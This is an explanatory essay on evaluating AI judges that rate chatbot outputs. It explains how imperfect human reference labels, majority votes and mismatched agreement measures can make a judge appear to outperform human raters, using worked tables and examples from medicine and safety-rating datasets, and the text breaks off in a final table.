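# When an AI judge can be said to outperform the human raters who supply its benchmark

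## State exactly what the AI judge is claimed to do better

An AI judge is an AI model that rates or labels outputs, usually those of another AI model. Papers also call it an AI rater, an autograder or an "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots). Developers use AI judges largely because human raters are slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) reports that its best autograder took less than a thousandth of the time and money that human graders without expert training needed.

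Some AI judges read a chatbot's replies and mark each one safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with that model, describes grading models that check whether each reply breaks the company's policies. The tested model's score is the share of replies that pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports a score of this kind, called the "safe completion rate".

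Researchers test such a judge by comparing its labels with other labels, usually from people. A rater is a person who labels items. An expert rater has relevant training, as a physician does for medical replies, while a crowd rater need not have any. Several raters who label the same item form a panel, and researchers may combine their labels by majority vote or by averaging. The reference label is the one researchers treat as correct. A gold standard is a reference without errors, and most human labels don't meet that standard. A claim that the judge beats people also needs a human comparator, which is the human performance the judge has to beat. The comparator can be one rater, the mean of several raters' individual scores, or a panel's combined label. The same study can therefore use human labels as both the reference and the comparator.

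### Scoring a judge with a two-by-two table

Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, gave chatbots medical questions, many of them with important information missing. An AI judge, the small OpenAI model GPT-5.4-nano, marked each reply as unsafe if it was overconfident, for example if it gave a definite diagnosis that the evidence could not support. Three physicians then rated a sample of the replies without seeing the judge's labels. They could assess 66 replies, and by majority vote they found 6 of them unsafe. The reported rates work out to these counts:

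| | Physicians: unsafe | Physicians: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 6 | 27 | 33 |
| Judge: safe | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 6 | 60 | 66 |

"Unsafe" is the positive label here. Four quantities come out of the table, if the physicians' majority is right:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the judge labels positive: 6 of 6, or 1.00.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the judge labels negative: 33 of 60, or 0.55.
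- Prevalence is the share of items that are truly positive: 6 of 66, or 9%.
- Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge labels correctly: 39 of 66, or 59%.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence, and it can be very misleading when prevalence is low. A judge that marked every reply safe would reach 91% accuracy on this sample without detecting any unsafe replies. The perfect sensitivity is also uncertain because it was measured on six unsafe replies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.61 to 1.00.

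The bigger caution is that the judge's sensitivity depends on how the physicians' labels are combined. If a reply counts as unsafe when any one of the three physicians marks it so, there are now 8 unsafe replies, and the judge catches 7 of them. Its sensitivity drops to 0.88, even though none of its own labels have changed.

Researchers commonly set this worry aside. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), for instance, estimates a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a sample that people have also labelled, and treats the human labels as correct. That is reasonable if the judge is a cheap substitute for people, but it cannot support a claim that the judge is better than people, because it assumes that the people made no mistakes.

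### What a 90% reference does to the score

When human labels are the reference, each human mistake the judge corrects counts as an error against the judge. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, give a simple example of how much this can distort the score. In a version of their example with 1,000 chatbot replies, half are truly unsafe. A panel's reference labels are right for 90% of the unsafe replies and 90% of the safe ones, so 100 labels are wrong.

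Judge A labels every reply correctly. It matches the reference on the 900 replies that the panel got right and disagrees with it on the other 100, so it scores 90%. Judge B repeats all 100 of the panel's mistakes and makes 100 more on replies that the panel got right. It matches the reference on the 800 replies where both are right and the 100 where both are wrong, so it also scores 90%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

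The example also includes a human comparator, rater C, who has the same training as the panel and most of its blind spots. C repeats 60 of the panel's mistakes and makes 30 others.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, where the panel is right (900 replies) | 900 | 800 | 870 |
| Right, where the panel is wrong (100 replies) | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| Score against the panel's labels | 90% | 90% | 93% |
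| True accuracy | 100% | 80% | 91% |

A study with data from only the third row would report that a human outperforms both AI judges by three points, even though one of those judges never makes a mistake.

With two possible labels, the arithmetic fits in one line. Let *S* be the judge's score against the reference, *r* the reference's own accuracy, and *e* the share of all items on which judge and reference are both wrong. The score gives the judge undeserved credit for the shared mistakes, *e*, and withholds credit for the mistakes that it corrected, 1 − *r* − *e*. So:

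true accuracy = *S* − *e* + (1 − *r* − *e*) = *S* + (1 − *r*) − 2*e*

With *S* and *r* both at 0.9, true accuracy is 1 − 2*e*, and *e* can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.1. Labelling more replies in the same way gives a more precise estimate of *S* but doesn't narrow the range of *e*. We could determine *e* by assuming conditional independence, which means that once the true answer is fixed, the judge's errors are unrelated to the panel's. A score of 90% would then mean that the judge is perfect. Resnick and colleagues think the assumption is generally unsafe, because a classifier may pick up on different features of an item than people do, or process them differently.

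A flawed reference can hide a good judge's lead or make a bad judge look better than it is, and rechecks of disputed items have had mixed results. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), people who could not see the benchmark labels re-decided items where at least one of two AI judges had disagreed with those labels. The new decisions increased the lead of the better judge, GPT-6 Astra, by 1.7 points on one task and 3.3 on another. By contrast, in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), a stronger model, GPT-5.5, re-graded 25 proofs that three AI judges had passed and a human grader had failed, and agreed with the human on 15. The sample is small and the re-grader was itself an AI, but the result is enough to rule out the idea that every disagreement is a human mistake.

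### Four claims that "outperforms" can hide

A statement that an AI judge outperforms human raters can mean at least four things:

1. The judge predicts a panel's verdict better than one member of the panel does.
2. The judge can replace one rater without adding disagreement.
3. The judge is right more often about a fact.
4. Using the judge leads to better decisions.

Claim 1 is about predicting what people will conclude. Researchers have made this claim in areas including conversational safety. It can be true of a judge whose verdicts are often wrong. Judge B, which is 80% accurate, would beat any panel member who matched the panel's verdict on fewer than 900 of the 1,000 replies. Dev and colleagues report a similar result. In what they call a small, preliminary pilot, their best autograder came as close to experts' scores as nonexpert graders did, and in some cases closer. How much that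 shows about correctness depends on how good the experts' scores are.

Papers usually support claim 2 with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labeled 90 chatbot responses for violations of a rubric, with two people labeling each response. Kappa between the AI judge and the people was 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between the people themselves. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two AI judges with three people on 80 samples of model reasoning and final responses, and found that the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. It concludes that the judges are a reliable proxy for human safety judgments. "Proxy" is the right word, because this kind of agreement shows that the judge can stand in for a rater, even when the rater is wrong.

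Claim 2 also gets easier to satisfy as the raters get worse. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, kappa between the human annotators was only 0.17. The AI judge was not distinguishably worse than a human rater, but that is a low bar when the raters agree so little with each other. Two leading models from different companies agreed with each other at 0.60. They may have found the right answers or made the same mistakes, and the labels are too unreliable to tell which. The paper concludes that no judge, human or AI, can be validated against them.

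Most readers take "outperforms" to mean claim 3, which needs evidence about the fact itself. Google DeepMind has made this kind of claim for an AI fact-checker, and OpenAI made one in the GPT-5 card for a grader with web access that looks for factual errors in replies. People who checked the same statements agreed with the grader 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements, where any difference in accuracy must lie, and found that the grader tended to identify more factual errors correctly than the people did. But catching more errors shows only higher sensitivity. A grader that flags more statements will tend to catch more errors and also raise more false alarms, so claim 3 needs counts of both.

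Claim 4 depends on what someone does with the labels. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate replies to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Yet choosing the top-scored reply for each prompt captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have achieved over random ones. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all the replies were good or all were bad, which doesn't help in choosing among replies to the same prompt. Within a prompt, the correlation fell to 0.27, and about two thirds of the pairs were ties. When Landesberg showed the same model two replies and asked which was better, the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61% on a matched set of two-way choices. The value of the decisions therefore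 depends on both the judge and how people use it.

The medical judge in the first table is another example. It may be very useful for screening replies and passing suspicious ones to a physician, because it caught all six that the physicians' majority found unsafe. But it is no good for estimating how often chatbots give unsafe replies, because it flagged 33 in total.

### Medicine has the same problem

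Doctors check a new diagnostic test, the index test, against the best test already available, the reference standard. If the new test is better, the cases it gets right and the reference standard gets wrong are counted as the new test's errors. *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) describes the difficulty: showing that a new test beats the current gold standard would ideally require a perfect judge, which doesn't exist. A new test can beat the gold standard only if the gold standard itself makes errors.

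The errors can be large. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI systems that look for inflammation around the roots of teeth, mentions a reference label with a sensitivity of 0.27 when checked against tissue under a microscope. Out of 100 diseased sites, such a label finds 27. If an AI found all 100, the label would count 73 of its correct findings as false alarms. Even so, *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) notes that the approval of tests routinely relies on apparent performance, meaning sensitivity and specificity measured against an imperfect reference. Bipasa Biswas, of the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out measures of agreement for comparing a new device with one that is not a reference standard. Calling these figures agreement helps a little, because it makes them harder to mistake for correctness.

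Medicine also separates claims 3 and 4. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes clinical validity, whether a test works in the patients of interest, from clinical utility, whether using it improves their health. A more sensitive test finds extra cases, but those patients may have a different prognosis from the ones the old test found. *Judging when improved test accuracy will lead to improved treatment outcomes* points out that inferring that treatment will help the extra patients requires further evidence and assumptions.

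The review by Umemneku Chikere and colleagues covers 209 articles on evaluating tests without a full gold standard, and most of the remedies carry over to AI judges:

- Where a gold standard exists but is expensive, researchers can apply it to some of the items and adjust statistically for the rest.
- Where they know how often the reference errs, they can correct the new test's scores by algebra.
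- Where they trust no single reference, a latent class model can infer the unseen true labels, and everyone's error rates, from the pattern of agreement.
- They can also build a better reference, by combining several imperfect tests under a fixed rule or by convening experts.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses the agreement between human annotators to bound their accuracy. Glasziou and colleagues recommend settling the cases where the two tests disagree with a "fair umpire", which is further evidence that may be imperfect but favours neither test and can be used to distinguish right labels from wrong ones. Resnick and colleagues define a judge's rater equivalence as the number of human raters needed for their combined label to score as well as the judge. This measure is relevant to claim 1, but a judge can have a high rater equivalence while repeating every mistake that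 the raters share.

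## Decide whether there is a right answer beyond the raters' opinions

An AI judge can be right more often than people only if the task has a right answer independent of the raters' opinions. Resnick and colleagues offer a decision tree for deciding whether a labelling task has such an answer and how to score the judge in each case. The tree is based on two properties of the task, which they call objectivity and equanimity.

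A task is objective if every item has a true answer, whatever the raters think. A patient either has a tumour or doesn't, so when two radiologists disagree, one of them is wrong. Whether a joke is funny is a matter of taste, so if 60% of people laugh, the other 40% haven't made a mistake.

A task has equanimity if a mistake does the same harm on an obvious item as on a borderline one. A missed tumour is just as bad for the patient whether it was easy or hard to see. But for the hospital, missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught could bring more legal trouble than missing one that only 60% would have caught. Whether reading the same scans has equanimity can therefore depend on whether the purpose is to protect patients or to limit the hospital's legal risk.

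The tree has four endings:

- If there is no true answer, score the judge against the raters' own labels, one rater at a time.
- If there is a true answer but obvious mistakes do more harm, score it in the same way. This is a practical choice. It penalises the judge more for missing an item on which 90% of raters agree than for missing one on which 60% do.
- If there is a true answer, all mistakes do equal harm and true labels are available, use the true labels, even if they cover only a sample of the items.
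- If there is a true answer and all mistakes do equal harm, but nobody has the true labels, no way of scoring against human labels has a theoretical justification.

### Why a majority vote misleads when opinions differ

Suppose that 60% of people would call every reply in a test set unsafe, and that there is no further fact about who is right. A judge that labels everything "unsafe" then satisfies 60% of people. It scores better than that against a panel's majority vote, because a majority vote exaggerates whichever opinion is more common. With three raters drawn at random, the chance that at least two of them choose "unsafe" is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, and it keeps rising as the panel grows:

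| Raters on the panel | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a judge that always labels "unsafe" | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% | 98% |

With 101 raters the judge looks nearly perfect, although 40% of people still object to every label it gives.

Majority votes can also rank two judges in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of people find each of 40 replies unsafe, and 40% find each of another 60 unsafe. On average, a judge that labels every reply "unsafe" agrees with 60% of people, and one that labels every reply "safe" agrees with 40%. But a large panel's majority would call only the first 40 replies unsafe, so the first judge would score 40% against the majority vote and the second would score 60%.

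The remedy is to score the judge against each rater's labels separately and average the scores. If the judge matches one rater on 70% of the replies, another on 62% and a third on 48%, its score is 60%. Resnick and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased estimate of how well the judge satisfies people, and that adding raters makes the estimate more precise without distorting it. The proof assumes that the labels reflect what the raters think, so careless clicks can still bias the score. The raters also have to represent the people whose opinions matter.

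Scores of this kind should look low, because no judge can score above 60% when opinion splits 60 to 40 on every reply. A randomly chosen human rater would match another only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). So the judge that labels everything "unsafe" beats a typical rater by eight points without reading the replies.

### When there is a true answer but nobody has it

Now suppose that each reply really is safe or unsafe, but the only labels come from raters who make mistakes. A bigger panel can help, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but no finite panel is guaranteed to give the right score. There is always some chance that most of its members get an item wrong, and then a judge that gets it right loses credit, as judge A did.

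The loss can be large. In one scenario that Resnick and colleagues work out, the judge labels 99% of items correctly, while raters mislabel 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones. The judge scores only 74% against a single rater and 88% against a panel of five. Even with more accurate raters, who agree with each other at a kappa of 0.82, the judge scores 94% against a single rater. These scenarios also favor panels, because in them a large enough panel always reaches the right label. If most people share a misconception about an item, adding raters makes the panel more likely to choose the wrong label.

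A panel of three can even reverse the true order of two judges when a single rater would get it right. Here is one of their counterexamples, put in terms of 1,000 replies:

| | Blatantly unsafe (200) | Safe (400) | Subtly unsafe (400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of raters who label them correctly | 96% | 90% | 54% |
| Replies judge D labels correctly | 180 | 240 | 320 |
| Replies judge E labels correctly | 120 | 320 | 200 |

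| Reference | Judge D | Judge E |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 74.0% | 64.0% |
| One rater | 61.5% | 61.4% |
| Majority of three raters | 63.1% | 63.3% |

The reversal happens because a correct label adds more expected matches on some types of reply than on others. If the reference is right with probability *p* on a type of reply, each extra correct label there adds *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, to the judge's expected number of matches. For a panel of three, that is 0.99 on the blatant replies, 0.94 on the safe ones and 0.12 on the subtle ones. Judge D has 60 more correct labels than E on the blatant replies and 120 more on the subtle ones, which together add 73.8 expected matches. Judge E has 80 more on the safe replies, which add 75.5.

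This reversal is tiny, and Resnick and colleagues acknowledge that the score differences in their counterexamples are small. I think the compression is worse, because a true lead of ten points almost disappears when scored against either human reference.

The same calculation gives the wrong order with a panel of five and the right order with a panel of seven, but nobody could tell from the labels alone which size was enough.

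Resnick and colleagues advise getting true labels for at least a sample of items, which they think is usually possible. Objective facts can usually be established eventually, for instance through a biopsy or a fraud investigation. That may be too optimistic for some safety tasks. A chatbot's instructions for making a poison either work or don't, but testing them is dangerous, so developers may have to rely on expert opinion alone.

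### Safety labels as policy and as opinion

Many safety labels can be read either way. Resnick and colleagues give the example of a platform's rule against "dehumanizing" posts. The platform can hold that every post has a right answer under its policy, so that disagreement among raters shows only that a post is hard to judge. Or it can treat the policy as general guidance, so that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of raters think so and very dehumanizing if 90% do.

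Researchers at Google and elsewhere have collected data that show how much the choice matters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 crowd raters in the United States label the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They then dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Each conversation also has a label from a trust-and-safety expert, one of the in-house staff who write rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations, and a pool of five experts checked it. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared the expert labels with the majority vote of the 104 remaining raters:

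| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% | 76% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% | 24% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The experts and the crowd's majority disagree on 34% of the conversations. If the experts are right, the majority has a sensitivity of 0.40 (20 of 50) and a specificity of 0.92 (46 of 50). If the majority is right, the experts have a sensitivity of 0.83 and a specificity of 0.61, which makes them look overcautious.

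An AI judge that copied the experts perfectly would score 100% against their labels and 66% against the crowd's majority. A judge that labelled everything "safe" would score 50% against the experts but 76% against the crowd's majority. The majority vote inflates that 76%, as in the invented example. Only 61% of the individual crowd ratings were "safe", so this judge would score 61% against individual ratings.

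Some of the disagreements seem to arise because some raters knew the policy less well than others. Agreement between the crowd and the experts, measured by a version of kappa for comparing two groups, was 0.20 overall but only 0.13 on "policy-specific guidelines", which cover matters such as endorsing brands. The experts marked one conversation unsafe because the chatbot wished a user fun with some fireworks, which are regulated goods. A rater who didn't know the policy well would be unlikely to guess that this made the conversation unsafe.

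Other disagreements look more like differences of opinion. Agreement was lowest, at 0.08, on conversations about gender and sexism, where the crowd's ratings were fairly consistent from one conversation to the next. Wang and colleagues take this consistency as a sign that random noise doesn't explain the gap, and they suggest treating such gaps as differences in expertise, since the experts know the institution's policies and the crowd knows some harms from experience. That is plausible, but a shared opinion and a shared blind spot would look the same in these data. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

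If the labels are opinions, it also matters whose opinions they are. When a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully agreed to wait, 71% of Black raters and 70% of Latine raters called the conversation unsafe, but only 44% of White raters did. A majority vote among the White raters alone would not have marked it unsafe. This is one conversation, with about 25 raters or fewer in each group. Across the whole dataset, the groups differed much less in how well they matched the experts.

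### When one rater would accept more than one label

A single rater can also find more than one label reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy, which occurs when the criteria allow several valid interpretations. Most studies use forced choice, where raters must pick one label. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which includes every label the rater considers reasonable.

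Forced choice can hide information that changes a decision. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters label a comment "toxic" and 70 label it "not toxic", and that a website removes any comment for which at least half of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label. The forced-choice labels don't show how many of the 70 would also have accepted "toxic". If none of them would, the comment stays up. If 21 of them would, 51 raters accept "toxic" and the website removes the comment.

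An AI judge may break such ties differently from people, and then its agreement with their forced choices is a poor guide to how useful it is. Guerdan and colleagues tested 9 commercial models on 11 rating tasks, using them to filter outputs and to estimate how common a property is. Standard validation picked judges that performed up to 31% worse than the ones picked using response sets. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, one measure of agreement favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error.

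These figures come partly from simulation, because the researchers had no response sets from the human raters and tried a range of assumptions about them, based on how the models behaved. How much a real study would lose depends on how its own raters handle ambiguous items. With fairly little extra work, a study can reduce the loss by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option or collecting both kinds of label for a small subset of items. In the experiments, 100 such pairs worked almost as well as complete information.

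### Which claims each case allows

If the labels are opinions, claim 3 (that the judge is right more often about a fact) does not apply, because there is no fact to be right about. The judge may still predict people's opinions better than one rater does (claim 1) or stand in for a rater (claim 2). It may also lead to better decisions (claim 4), if a better decision means one that more people agree with.

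If there is a true answer but obvious mistakes do more harm than subtle ones, scores against individual raters can again support claims 1 and 2. They also give some support to claim 4, to the extent that agreement among raters tracks how much harm a mistake does. They can't establish claim 3, because a judge could avoid every obvious mistake and still do badly on the hard items.

If there is a true answer and all mistakes do equal harm, true labels can establish claim 3, but claim 4 still depends on how people use the judge. Without true labels, agreement with raters supports only claims 1 and 2. Claim 3 then needs extra evidence or assumptions about the raters' errors.

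One objection is that most safety tasks mix fact, policy and opinion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even strict instructions can't remove all subjectivity. In the DICES data, for example, a rater's overall label for a conversation is "unsafe" if they answer "yes" to any of 16 questions, so promoting a brand and inciting hatred produce the same label.

It helps to separate the questions before scoring anything. Whether a reply promotes a brand depends mostly on the policy, so people who know the policy can supply the reference labels. Whether a reply is demeaning is a question for a broad range of people, scored one rater at a time. Some questions are hard to classify this way. Even "regulated goods" takes some judgement, because the law on fireworks differs between American states. For these questions, a study can score the judge against both experts and crowd raters and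 report both results. A judge that beats crowd raters only on the experts' labels is better at applying the developer's policy, but it may be no better at recognising what people find harmful.

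## Check that the AI judge and the humans were scored against the same labels

A study has to score the AI judge and the human comparator against the same reference labels. Many studies instead report how well the judge agrees with a panel's combined label, such as a majority vote, and compare this with how well two human raters agree with each other. This favors the judge, because combining a panel's labels cancels much of the raters' random error, and only the judge is scored against the combined label. The judge's figure is usually higher, which makes the judge seem to have outperformed people.

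### Five raters and a judge that is no better

Suppose that each reply really is safe or unsafe, and that five raters each label 80% of the replies correctly and make mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time. The majority label is right 94.2% of the time, much more often than any one rater's, because at least three raters must mislabel the same reply for it to be wrong.

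An AI judge that is also 80% accurate and makes independent mistakes would agree with the majority when both are right (0.8 × 0.942) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.058), which comes to 76.5% of the time. A paper could truthfully report that the judge agrees with the human consensus 76.5% of the time while humans agree with each other 68% of the time, even though the judge is only as accurate as each human. A sixth human of the same skill would also score 76.5% against the majority.

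The false lead grows with the panel:

| Raters in the panel | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority | 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Judge's agreement with the majority | 68% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 79.3% | 80% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 68% |

So if a study keeps using agreement between two raters as the human score, more careful reference labels will bias the comparison further in the AI judge's favor.

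A judge can be clearly less accurate than the raters and get the same score. With the panel of five, a judge that is 70.4% accurate agrees with the majority 68% of the time, which matches the raters' score. It gets about 30% of the replies wrong, one and a half times as many as a rater, yet a paper could describe its agreement with people as "human-level".

People can match a majority vote more often than they match each other, even when there is no true answer. If opinion splits 60 to 40 on every reply, two people agree 52% of the time, but one person matches the majority vote of 101 people about 60% of the time.

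### The same mismatch with correlations

When raters give scores instead of yes-or-no labels, researchers often measure agreement with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Correlations inflate in the same way, and a short formula gives the size of the inflation.

Treat each rater's score for an item as the sum of two parts, one that all the raters share and one that is peculiar to that rater. Scale the scores so that their total variance is 1. If two raters correlate at *p*, the shared part has a variance of *p* and the individual part has the remaining 1 − *p*. Averaging *k* raters leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by *k*, so the average has a variance of *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. In the average of a very large panel, only the shared part remains. The correlation between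 the mean of *k* raters and the mean of a very large panel is then:

*p* / (√*p* × √(*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*)) = √(*kp* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*p*))

For a single rater, *k* is 1 and the formula reduces to √*p*. Since *p* is below 1, its square root is always larger than *p* itself:

| Correlation between two raters (*p*) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater with a very large panel's mean | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
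| Mean of three raters with a very large panel's mean | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The jump is proportionally largest where raters agree least. At *p* = 0.10, a judge no better than a single rater would seem to agree with the raters three times as much as the raters agree with each other.

The formula assumes that the raters are equally good and that their idiosyncrasies are unrelated. Real raters don't meet these assumptions, so the formula needs to be tested on them.

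### 350 conversations and 112 raters

The DICES conversations make a good test because so many raters labelled each one. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used the labels of 112 crowd raters and asked five language models to rate the same 350 conversations. They then measured how well each model's ratings, and each rater's, correlated with the share of raters who had called a conversation unsafe.

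The median rater's correlation was 0.51. If that is √*p*, then *p* is 0.26, and the formula makes two predictions that Movva and colleagues' other figures can check:

| | Formula, with *p* = 0.26 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of three raters with the mean of all | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mean of one half of the raters with the mean of the other half | 0.95 | 0.95 |

For the two halves, the square root disappears because both means still contain some noise and the correlation is the product of two equal roots. Using only one number from the median rater, the formula reproduces both of the other human figures to two decimal places, so its assumptions can't be badly wrong for this panel.

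The best model, GPT-4, reached 0.59 when it had to give a yes-or-no label as the raters did. That is higher than 81% of the individual raters and lower than the mean of any typical three. To put the model on a scale of raters, solve the formula for *k*, with *r* as the model's correlation:

*k* = *r*²(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *r*²))

With *r* at 0.59, *k* is 1.5, which means GPT-4 predicted the panel about as well as the average of one and a half raters would. This *k* is a rough version of the rater equivalence that Resnick and colleagues define.

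Movva and colleagues compared the model and the raters fairly by scoring both against the same average. Each rater's own labels are part of that average, but they make up only 1 part in 112, so they hardly affect it. If the paper had instead used the correlation between pairs of raters, as is common, the human figure would have been 0.26 by the formula, and GPT-4 would have appeared more than twice as good as a person, when its real lead over the median rater is 0.08.

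Even that lead depended on the prompt. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.59 when it had to analyse the conversation before giving a rating. When it gave only a rating, its yes-or-no labels correlated at 0.47, which is below the median rater and equivalent to about 0.8 of a rater. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did worse with the analysis, falling from 0.58 to 0.53.

The figure of "one and a half raters" also doesn't mean that GPT-4 errs as a rater does. Because the two halves of the panel agreed so closely, Movva and colleagues conclude that human noise can't explain the cases where the model departs from the consensus. The patterns they found in these cases show that GPT-4 was consistently applying a somewhat different standard. It passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe, and in 17 of them the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given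 a harmless answer. It also flagged 21 conversations that most raters called safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot had said something biased that the raters didn't mind, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark.

The five models in these results all date from 2024 or earlier. A later study tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, on the same conversations, but it used them to compare demographic groups and had no human comparator for them.

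### Why one model can match several people

That study is Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, and it explains where the advantage of a model over a single rater comes from. The researchers start from a group's average judgment, for example the share of women who would call an online comment toxic. Neither a person nor a model can observe this share directly, so both can only estimate it. If *k* people or *k* runs of a model each make an estimate and someone averages them, the expected squared error has three parts:

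error = bias² + *γV* + (1 − *γ*)*V*/*k*

Bias is how far the estimates are off on average. *V* is how much individual estimates vary around their average, and *γ* is the correlation between the errors of two estimators. The middle term is error that the estimators share, so averaging does not remove it, and only the last term shrinks as *k* grows.

When the researcher draws people at random from the group and they report their own opinions, the first two terms are zero. All of their error is in the last term, which is large when *k* is 1. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so it has little scatter, but running it more often doesn't reduce its bias. Comparing one person with one model therefore favors the model most.

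Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each labeled for toxicity by at least 50 members of the group in question. A model's single estimate of the share of women who would call a comment toxic was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

A model can match the average of several women's labels without being very accurate. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. One woman's label counts as either 100% or 0%, so it misses the true share by 40 points or by 60, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Averaging four women's labels reduces it to 0.06. A model that answers "85%" every time is wrong by 25 percentage points, but its squared error is 0.25², or about 0.06, so it matches the four women. Where 90% of women agree, a model that matches four of them can still be off by 15 points.

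The woman in this example answered the question "Is this toxic?", while the model answered "What share of women would find this toxic?", so her answer isn't a mistake. Amin and colleagues call it a category error to treat people as sources of individual judgments and models as predictors of averages, and they want both assessed as estimators of the same quantity. They make this point in defence of models, but it also limits what their figure of three to five labels can show, because a yes-or-no vote is a poor way to express an estimate of 60%.

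In a fairer test, people answered the same question as the models. Separate groups of people estimated what share of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic, without seeing that group's own labels. For all three groups, single model estimates had lower error than single human estimates. The models' estimates varied less, as the theory predicts, and were also less biased, because people consistently underestimated how many would find the comments toxic. On these 120 comments, then, models were better than individual people at predicting a group's judgments.

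The advantage has limits that an overall average can hide. People did significantly better than most of the models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently, and by how much. On the DICES conversations, GPT-OSS-120B's error rose steadily as the groups became more specific, and was generally higher for smaller racial groups. Movva and colleagues had found something similar with GPT-4. When asked which of two racial groups had rated a conversation more unsafe, it gave answers that had almost no correlation with the real differences.

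### How recent papers handle the comparison

Papers still treat the gap between a judge's agreement with the raters' average and the raters' agreement with each other as evidence. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score business advice written by another model. To validate the judge, they had 16 practising managers rate the advice for ten scenarios from 1 to 5 on four criteria, which gave 40 scores per manager. The judge's rank correlation with the managers' mean scores was 0.715, while the average correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158. They conclude that the judge aligns with the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any single expert aligns with another.

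Taken literally, this is false, since at least one pair of managers correlated at 0.88. The larger problem is that 0.158 is the wrong human figure. If *p* is 0.158, the formula predicts that one manager would correlate at about 0.34 with the mean of the other fifteen. Using that figure reduces the judge's lead from 0.56 to about 0.37, so the mismatch accounts for roughly a third of the original lead.

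The rest may be real. The formula makes the judge equivalent to about eleven managers, but that number is very sensitive to the correlation between managers. If the true correlation were 0.20, the judge would be equivalent to 7 managers, and if it were 0.10, to 36. An average over 40 scores from ten scenarios can't distinguish these cases with much confidence.

A correlation also doesn't show whether two sets of scores are at the same level. The judge ranked the advice much as the managers did, but its average score was 3.53 and theirs was 4.58, and it came within one point of their mean only 57.5% of the time. This may not matter to someone who uses the judge to compare two versions of a prompt, but a firm that wanted to know whether managers would accept the advice would get the wrong answer.

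Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, report both comparisons, which makes the size of the effect easy to see. They study image generators that write a plan before drawing, and an AI judge scores how well each image shows what the prompt described. Four people scored 168 of the images on the same three-point scale:

| | Judge | Humans |
|---|---|---|
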